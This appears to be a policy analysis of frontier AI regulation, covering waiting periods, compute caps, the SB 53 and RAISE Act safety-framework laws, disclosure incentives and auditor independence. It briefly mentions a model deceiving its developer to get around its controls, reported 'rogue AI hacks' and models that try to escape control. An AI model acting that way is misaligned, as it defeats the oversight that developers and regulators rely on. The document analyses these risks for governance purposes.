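Even perfect compliance with a waiting period might not delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added a wait to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. By comparison, Amodei argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but the explanation for the small effect is plausible wherever successive AI models are close in ability.

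Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a critical level. Six such waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. A longer wait would help, but developers would also gain more by secretly breaking it.

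### When computation stops tracking danger

The main objection to all limits on computation is that the number of operations is a poor measure of what a model can do, and getting worse. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then after two years a cap of 10²⁶ operations allows a model that would once have taken 4 × 10²⁶. To hold ability constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would then be looking for hidden sites with 8,000 chips instead of 32,000.

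Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computing. A rule that counts only the small model's training will miss this transfer. The regulator could add the large model's computing to the total, but only if it knew where the training data came from, which chip records don't show.

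Developers also use computing power after the initial training. Some of it goes to reinforcement learning, which is still training, so a well-drafted rule can count it. But a finished model can do better when it reasons for longer or when many copies work together, and a cap on training doesn't cover either. For example, a developer could stay under the cap and use its chips to run a million copies.

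Defenders of these limits reply that a threshold can select the few developers who must do more, such as testing their models thoroughly, without measuring danger precisely, and that a mistake then leads to an unnecessary test instead of a ban. Harack and colleagues assume rapid algorithmic progress and consider rules for using AI as well as training it. Training and use both require chips, so inspectors who can account for chip use could check compliance with either kind of rule. This would cover the million copies, but it would also mean inspecting ordinary business.

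Automating AI research may also make computing power a better target for limits. Anthropic suggests that if AI systems could build their successors without human help, the pace of progress would depend on the supply of computing power and on how fast the systems found ways to use it more efficiently. Limiting chips would then also slow the search for better algorithms, to the extent that the search requires experiments.

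These replies work better for triggers and temporary delays than for permanent ceilings. To contain the same danger over time, a regulator would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and would have more developers to inspect each time. The waiting period doesn't require counting operations, but somebody still has to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last, and developers would have a reason to make it look weaker.

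### Who would gain from a slower pace

David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that assessments and audits "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses with many small custom models could not. The arithmetic supports this, since a compliance bill of $50 million a year is 0.5 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million.

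According to Parekh, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most of the businesses Sacks has in mind. It would still cover start-ups trying to catch up with the leaders, which are the competitors an incumbent most wants to stop. The exemption also leaves a gap because safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Distillation makes those models more capable.

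The parts of the plan affect competitors differently. Testing and auditing cost every frontier company a similar amount, which favours the largest. The waiting period mainly affects the company with the best model, because a company that is behind can keep working with models it already has. A cap on training computation favours the leader if models trained before the cap remain in use. Critics can also cite Amodei's own September essay, in which he says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

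Sacks made a different objection in August, after Amodei defended regulation online. He predicted that an approval agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same rules (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shares part of this worry and warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Exempting American companies from inspection wouldn't remove that risk, because China then couldn't verify an American promise and would have little reason to make one of its own.

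## Safety frameworks that developers write and publish

A cap on computing power requires a government to set the limit and inspectors to enforce it. California and New York have taken a less intrusive approach. They let each large developer write its own safety rules, but require it to publish them and can fine it for breaking them. Companies call this document a safety framework, and it describes how the developer tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds one. Anyone can check that a framework exists, but checking that the developer follows it is much harder.

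### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same two thresholds and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services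 to run the scheme. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Duty of a large developer | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Describes how it "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Explain important changes to the framework | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report with each new model | Summarises risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Same |
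| Report on risks from using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The ten topics include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside evaluators. The laws don't require the developer to use outside evaluators, and its report on a new model doesn't have to include separate results with and without safeguards.

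A large developer commits a violation if it

- fails to publish or send a required document,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith,
- fails to report a serious incident, or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

SB 53 defines a serious incident narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model broke into a hospital's network and did $20 million of damage but injured nobody, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first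 rogue AI hacks* that an incident involving OpenAI fell outside the law.

### A fine of at most $1 million

A fine deters a violation only if the fine, multiplied by how much the violation raises the chance of paying it, is at least what the developer gains. Suppose a developer has promised a test that costs $4 million, and the fine for skipping it is $1 million. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, it would save $3 million by skipping the test. If the state caught 40 percent of violators and wrongly fined 10 percent of honest developers, the fine would deter only violations worth at most $300,000 to the developer.

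A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A company with $10 billion in revenue takes in that much in less than an hour, so launching a model one day early could be worth many times the fine.

The maximum penalty depends on how courts count violations, which neither law specifies. If a developer promised a weekly test and skipped it for a year, a court might find one violation or 52. The maximum in California would be $1 million or $52 million. In New York it would be $1 million or $154 million, if the higher rate applied to every missed test after the first.

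Legislators considered heavier penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut New York's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million. A $10 million fine would have deterred a developer from skipping the $4 million test if skipping it raised the chance of a fine by at least 40 percentage points. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing used in training. At a rate of 10 percent, the penalty for a $200 million training run would have been $20 million.

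Besides paying the fine, a developer that sells to banks and hospitals could lose far more than $1 million in business if the attorney general proved that it had lied about safety. But somebody has to discover the lie first, and neither law requires an outside audit.

California relies partly on employees to report violations. Staff who manage the risk of serious incidents may report them to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These employees could provide the informed challenge that outside audits usually lack. New York's final act omits whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

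### Why vague promises are safer

A developer that must keep its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose one developer promises 50 specific actions a year and has a 2 percent chance of failing at each despite an honest effort. It will break one promise a year on average, which could cost it $1 million. A competitor that makes only five such promises can expect to pay at most $100,000, and one that promises to act "as appropriate" can expect to pay almost nothing.

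Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, calls this incentive perverse because the law rewards frameworks that reduce the risk of a violation instead of the risk of a catastrophe. Larger fines would make the problem worse. If the maximum fine were $10 million, the developer with 50 promises could expect to pay up to that much each year for honest mistakes. Larger fines would therefore work well only alongside minimum standards for what a framework must promise.

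The wording of a promise also determines who can check it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies, which contain clauses like these.

| Clause | Who can check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will publish test results with each model | Anyone | Its website on the release date |
| It will review the framework every year | Anyone, if it publishes a dated review | Dated copies of the document |
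| It will repeat its tests every three months | Insiders | Test records and staff |
| Only a few experts will have access to the model | Insiders | Access logs |
| It will keep risk at an "acceptable" level | Nobody | None, unless it defines the level |
| It "may" pause development | Nobody | None, because doing nothing also complies |

Outsiders have caught at least one breach of a promise of the first kind. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. For such promises the pass-rate gap is close to 1, so even a modest fine can work if the developer gains little by breaking them. For the last two clauses the gap is zero and no fine can work, because a careful developer and a careless one can both claim to have complied.

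A developer can make a vague clause checkable by adding a number. If it promised that attempts to get around its safeguards would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, anyone with an account could test the claim. None of the twelve companies set a measurable target of this kind. OpenAI came closer by setting its threshold for AI that improves itself at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Insiders could check that, although they might argue about what counts as a generation.

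Some clauses depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models already available. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. An auditor checking such a clause would need to know about the safeguards of several companies, including some that never agreed to an audit.

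A developer can also drop an inconvenient promise. Both laws require it to publish the new version of its framework and its reasons for the change, but they allow 30 days to do so. It could therefore drop a test, release the model the same day and explain the change a month later.

Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, separate from its existing safety policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policy because it was more comprehensive. A developer could respond to these laws by writing a shorter document for the regulator and keeping its more ambitious promises elsewhere, though none of this shows why Anthropic wrote two documents.

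### When silence counts as bad news

Developers also choose how much to reveal about what they find. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, why staying silent may not help a company with bad results. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each developer can prove its own score, and customers know this. If nobody published, customers would assume an average score of 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The average among those still silent would then be 0.25, so every developer above 0.25 would publish too. The average keeps halving until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

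As Polinsky and Shavell noted, this chain breaks if some firms never tested. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye had worked out the consequences in 1985. Suppose only half of developers have evidence, and customers can't tell which half. Those with evidence publish if their score is above some cut-off, t. The silent group then contains

- the half without evidence, whose average score is 0.5, and
- a fraction t of the other half, whose average score is t/2.

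The average score of the whole silent group is

(½ × ½ + ½t × ½t) / (½ + ½t) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t).

A developer at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. Developers with evidence of a score below 0.41 stay silent, and customers treat them as if they had scored 0.41.

In general, if a share n of developers has no evidence, the cut-off is √n / (1 + √n).

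| Developers with evidence | Those below this score stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

Even if only one developer in 100 has no evidence, developers with the worst results can still gain a little by staying silent. An auditor can therefore help a lot by confirming that a test took place, even without seeing the result, because staying silent about a test that everyone knows about hurts the developer.

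A developer can also choose whether to gather evidence. Suppose half of developers have evidence and one developer doesn't know its own score. If it doesn't test, customers treat it as if it scored 0.41. If it tests in private, it can publish a score above 0.41 and hide a lower one, so customers treat it as if it scored 0.59 on average. A private test is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than the extra 0.17 is worth to the developer.

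Now suppose the law makes developers publish every result. Customers then know that a silent developer never tested, so they assume the average score of 0.5. A developer that tests and publishes also gets 0.5 on average, so one that cares only about its customers' opinion wouldn't pay for a test. Polinsky and Shavell found this trade-off between disclosure and testing.

SB 53 partly avoids this problem. If a developer promises a particular test in its framework, skipping that test is a violation, so the developer can't escape the duty to publish by not gathering the evidence. But the developer chooses which tests to promise, so it can leave out a test that it suspects would go badly, and an outsider may never know that anyone considered it.

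Both laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As with missing evidence, readers can't treat every redaction as bad news, because some are necessary. This benefits a developer with something to hide. The laws require the developer to give a reason for each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the reason was genuine.

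### What companies disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored what AI companies reveal about their main models, from training data to effects on users. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises to the US government. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' safety frameworks.

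| | Wan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Method | 100 indicators | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria |
| Typical score | average 41 out of 100 | average 53% | median 18% |
| Highest | IBM, 95 | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The average score on the transparency index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added new companies in 2025, so the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing it used for training, but stopped doing so in 2025.

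Both state laws use training computation to decide which developers are covered, but it is among the facts companies are least willing to disclose. An outsider often can't tell whether a developer has passed 10²⁶ operations. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, SB 53 requires it to consider whether outsiders can verify them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the index. The scores don't fit the theory that silence is always a bad sign. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The three most transparent companies sell mainly to other businesses. Few people read about training data before choosing a chatbot, but business customers can ask detailed questions before they sign a contract and may be more suspicious of a supplier that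 won't answer.

Companies often publish safety test results, but usually without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score is due to that overlap.

Missing evidence in the White House study is hard to interpret. Companies made the promises in 2023 and 2024, and Wang and colleagues searched for documents published up to the end of 2024. A company scored zero on an indicator if it had done nothing or had acted without publishing enough evidence. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them hardly develop models, and others may have kept their security measures secret for good reason. The low average is poor evidence of weak security, but it does show that the public cannot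 verify the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a proposal based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and reducing risk, and a second scored those on governance. Two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The standard is deliberately ambitious, so a median of 18 percent doesn't mean companies do only 18 percent of what is reasonable. The scores measure what a company promises in its document, not what it does. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 percent, but its score deserves some caution because the researchers worked at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework.

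All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. A company that can suppress an unfavourable report can commission several and publish the best. If a poor model has a 30 percent chance of a favourable report from any one evaluator, and the evaluators work independently, a company that hires three has a 66 percent chance of getting at least one. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments that a developer carries out under its framework, but a developer could commission others outside the framework. The ban on misleading statements might cover this practice if somebody discovered the unpublished reports.

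Frameworks also became weaker while the researchers were studying them. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety arguments in response to red-teaming and new analysis, but changed this to say it may update them if necessary. It also removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can weaken its public wording without changing what it does. Neither company explained its changes clearly. Anthropic, by contrast, published detailed reasons in 2026 when it removed its promise to pause development even if competitors did not.

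### Why let developers write the rules?

Developers know more than legislators about what their models can do and how to test them. A law that listed the required tests in 2025 could easily be out of date by the end of 2026. Developers would also know exactly what to prepare for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, therefore recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state lets companies design their own precautions but collects evidence about whether those precautions work.

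The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviewed the approach a year after SB 53 passed. Its report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), argues that governments could lock in bad rules by acting too early or leave the public exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. On this view, even an inadequate framework is useful, because legislators can learn from it what to fix.

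Self-written rules also let companies try different methods. When Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, the total came to 54 percent, three times the median. A regulator could require every company to adopt clauses that one already uses, and the others would struggle to argue that those clauses are impossible. But companies would soon notice that publishing an ambitious clause could turn it into a legal duty, and might not publish the next one.

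Vague wording also has some merit, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work against a model that tries to escape control. A company that committed to a precise but mistaken threshold might waste effort meeting it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are more useful for helping companies learn than for holding them to account. SB 53 uses the same document for both purposes, although the frequent revisions a company needs to make as it learns can make its rules harder for a regulator to enforce.

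The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some of the people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is more critical, warning that without strong outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The law's first year supports this warning in one respect, since California has so far relied heavily on trust and set up little verification.

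### Reviewing whether developers keep their promises

California came close to requiring outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety protocols. One version of SB 53 would have required these audits every year starting in 2030, according to a July 2025 analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill, which a September analysis for the Assembly called a "very light-touch approach". Early drafts of the RAISE Act also required audits. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outside verifiers.

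Developers can still commission such a review voluntarily. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could work at three levels of ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also codebases and monitoring systems |
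| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the developer fails | It delays nothing | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would hardly affect a developer's incentives, because the reviewer couldn't tell whether a test took place and a developer that failed would lose nothing. A reviewer with access to interviews and internal reports could check many of the promises that only insiders can now verify. The power to delay a launch would deter more than the statutory fine. If a new model earned $5 million a day, a two-week delay would cost its developer $70 million.

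Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have hidden from their managers. They also warn that a reviewer may see security weaknesses that would help someone steal a model. One study found 247 security incidents that outside companies had caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The fixed costs of reviews burden small developers most, but the $500 million revenue threshold would exempt most of them from a mandatory scheme.

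Anthropic and G42 have promised regular outside reviews. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic limited these reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Homewood and colleagues draw the same distinction between compliance (whether a company does what its framework says) and adequacy (whether doing so is enough to control the risk). A developer that promises very little can pass every compliance review. Stricter reviews could make frameworks vaguer, because developers would be more likely to be caught breaking specific promises.

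Schwab proposes that New York require four kinds of outside assessment. Assessors would check whether the developer follows its framework, repeat its capability tests, try to defeat its safeguards, and judge whether the framework itself is adequate. Schwab considers the last arguably the most important and the hardest, because no accepted standard exists.

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", and a new state office has the power to write rules for carrying out the act. The office could decide that a clause is detailed enough only if it includes a measurement, a deadline or the name of the person responsible. A developer's promise might still be weak, but an assessor could tell whether the developer had kept it.

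## Outside verifiers: who pays them and what they may see

An assessor who finds that a developer broke its promises must also be willing to report it. That willingness depends partly on who chose the assessor, who pays them and who decides whether they get more work. In 2026 several American states and the White House set up schemes for outside audits of AI companies. Most of these schemes let the company choose its auditor.

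### The schemes of 2026

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The first, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations", private bodies that a state agency recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for recognition and the procedures for withdrawing it. The bill's text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets a verifier charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

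A developer that hires an outside verifier may gain some protection in court. If somebody sues over harm from the developer's model, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier drafts offered much more protection. One made certification a defence to liability, and a later one created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person would have had to disprove.

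Suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim that it would lose half the time. A certificate that cuts its chance of losing to 40 percent is worth $10 million, and a presumption that cuts it to 20 percent is worth $30 million. More developers would seek certification for the larger reward, but a careless developer would also gain more by finding a verifier that certifies anyone.

The legislature also dropped plans for a state commission and state safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those amendments but still considered a California scheme premature.

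The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months. They must list any gaps in their evidence or access. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the register.

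AB 1405 has two gaps. The auditor must give its report to the client, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Individual auditors also can't negotiate for a job with the client during an audit, but they can start work there the day after the audit ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months.

Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031, and the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it, according to an official analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Developers can use a certificate as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not against the attorney general, and only for the kinds of harm the verifier was approved to assess. They lose this benefit if they behaved recklessly, misled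 the verifier or failed to make a correction it required.

The department can revoke a verifier's approval if a model it certified causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and that harm exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This gives verifiers a stake in what happens after certification. But the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, and the rarest harms probably won't have occurred by then.

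Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed a White House accord that promises internal controls and outside audits. The accord is only "morally binding", a phrase quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The September text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

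The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the argument is sound because a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review of one product.

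Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's safety law.

| Scheme | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the developer gains | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Developer, from bodies the state recognises | Developer, in most cases | Evidence in lawsuits | No |
| AB 1405 | Developer, from the register | Developer, in most cases | Nothing directly | No, but auditors must register |
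| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from up to five approved verifiers | The rules name no payer | Evidence in private lawsuits | No |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Goodwill | No |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer | Compliance with the law | Yes, if large |

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this bill and Connecticut's pilot share a design flaw, which is that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

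### Why a chosen auditor gains from leniency

SB 813 stops a developer from paying a verifier extra for a good result, but the developer still chooses which verifier to hire next year. Suppose a verifier earns $500,000 a year in profit from a client that will probably stay for ten years, and a bad report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. A bad report then costs the verifier $2.5 million on average.

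Fear of exposure, however, gives the verifier a reason to be strict. Suppose it would lose all its future business, worth $15 million, if a later check showed that it had passed a developer it should have failed. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, leniency costs the verifier $750,000 on average, which is less than it gains by being lenient. At 20 percent, the average cost rises to $3 million, and the verifier does better by being strict.

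A large firm has more to lose, but the person who signs the report may not. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accountancy firms in the world when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, and the scandal over those accounts destroyed the firm. The partners who handled Enron depended on that one client far more than the firm did.

Leniency can also spread without any dishonest auditors. Suppose two honest firms each pass 90 percent of careful developers, but one passes 10 percent of careless developers and the other passes 60 percent. If a regulator picked the firm at random, a careless developer would pass 35 percent of the time. If the developer chooses, it picks the second firm and passes 60 percent of the time. The gap between careful and careless developers' pass rates then falls from 55 to 30 percentage points, so the smallest reward that would motivate a $3 million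 safety effort rises from about $5.5 million to $10 million. The lenient firm also wins more business, and may not know that its leniency is the reason.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays. In 1970, the agency Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while its competitor Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average, but the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also started charging the companies.

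### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit by an outside firm, which the plants chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution control board and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

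The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had their audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
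4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust. The technicians' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an invented reading would help the client most.

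Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The difference therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants responded by cutting pollution an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters cut the most. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board can close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

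The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so the results don't show how much each rule contributed. The higher fee may have had an effect on its own, since many plants had been paying less than an honest set of measurements costs.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest, and the behaviour of firms that worked under both systems is a reason not to rely on an auditor's reputation. But pollution is much easier to audit than AI safety. Particulate matter has a legal limit in milligrams per cubic metre, and a second technician can check a reading by measuring the same chimney. There is no such limit for deciding whether a company's safeguards are "adequate", and two competent teams could disagree in good faith.

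Back-checks can still work for the parts of an AI audit that others can repeat. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, or reread a sample of the logs. For open-ended work, a regulator could have someone plant known flaws in a copy of the developer's monitoring system and pay auditors according to how many they find. This would measure auditors' skill and effort, but not their willingness to report a real flaw that would embarrass a client.

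Randomly assigning auditors is harder when there are few companies. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors who could all take the same measurements, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer. A random draw might choose a team that lacks the right skills or has just seen a competitor's secrets. A regulator could instead draw from a short list of qualified teams, rotate them every few years and let a developer object to a team if it gives a reason.

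The fall in pollution also depended on the board's power to punish. An honest auditor hired under the White House accord would report to a company with no legal duty to fix anything.

### Other ways to reward strictness

Government employees could do the audits, so that no auditor's income depended on a client. They could also use classified information about threats. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and an administration that favours the industry could pressure its own inspectors. American bank supervision is a compromise: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges national banks for supervision but hires and pays the examiners itself. A levy on AI developers could fund government auditors in the same way.

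Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer a market of private auditors under a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. They model this non-profit on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. They also recommend standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The non-profit could organise the back-checks that make leniency risky for auditors.

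AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose money if they underestimated a developer's risk. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion. Each year, a careful developer has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a loss of that size, and a careless one has a 2 percent chance. Mistaking the careless developer for the careful one costs the insurer an average of $15 million a year, so it has a good reason to pay for inspections. The developer may choose its insurer, but an insurer that wins clients by being lenient will eventually lose money on their claims.

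However, an insurer that covers this careless developer has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and by then the managers who sold the policy may have collected their bonuses and left. Insurance also covers losses only up to a limit. A catastrophe that causes $100 billion in damage would cost the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion, so the insurer has no reason to pay for precautions that matter only in the larger one. Some insurers don't want to cover AI risks at all and have asked to exclude them, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide on these requests quickly. Insurance is therefore best suited to moderate harms that occur often enough to generate claims.

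Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. A regulator would lose its licence if its clients missed the government's targets. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

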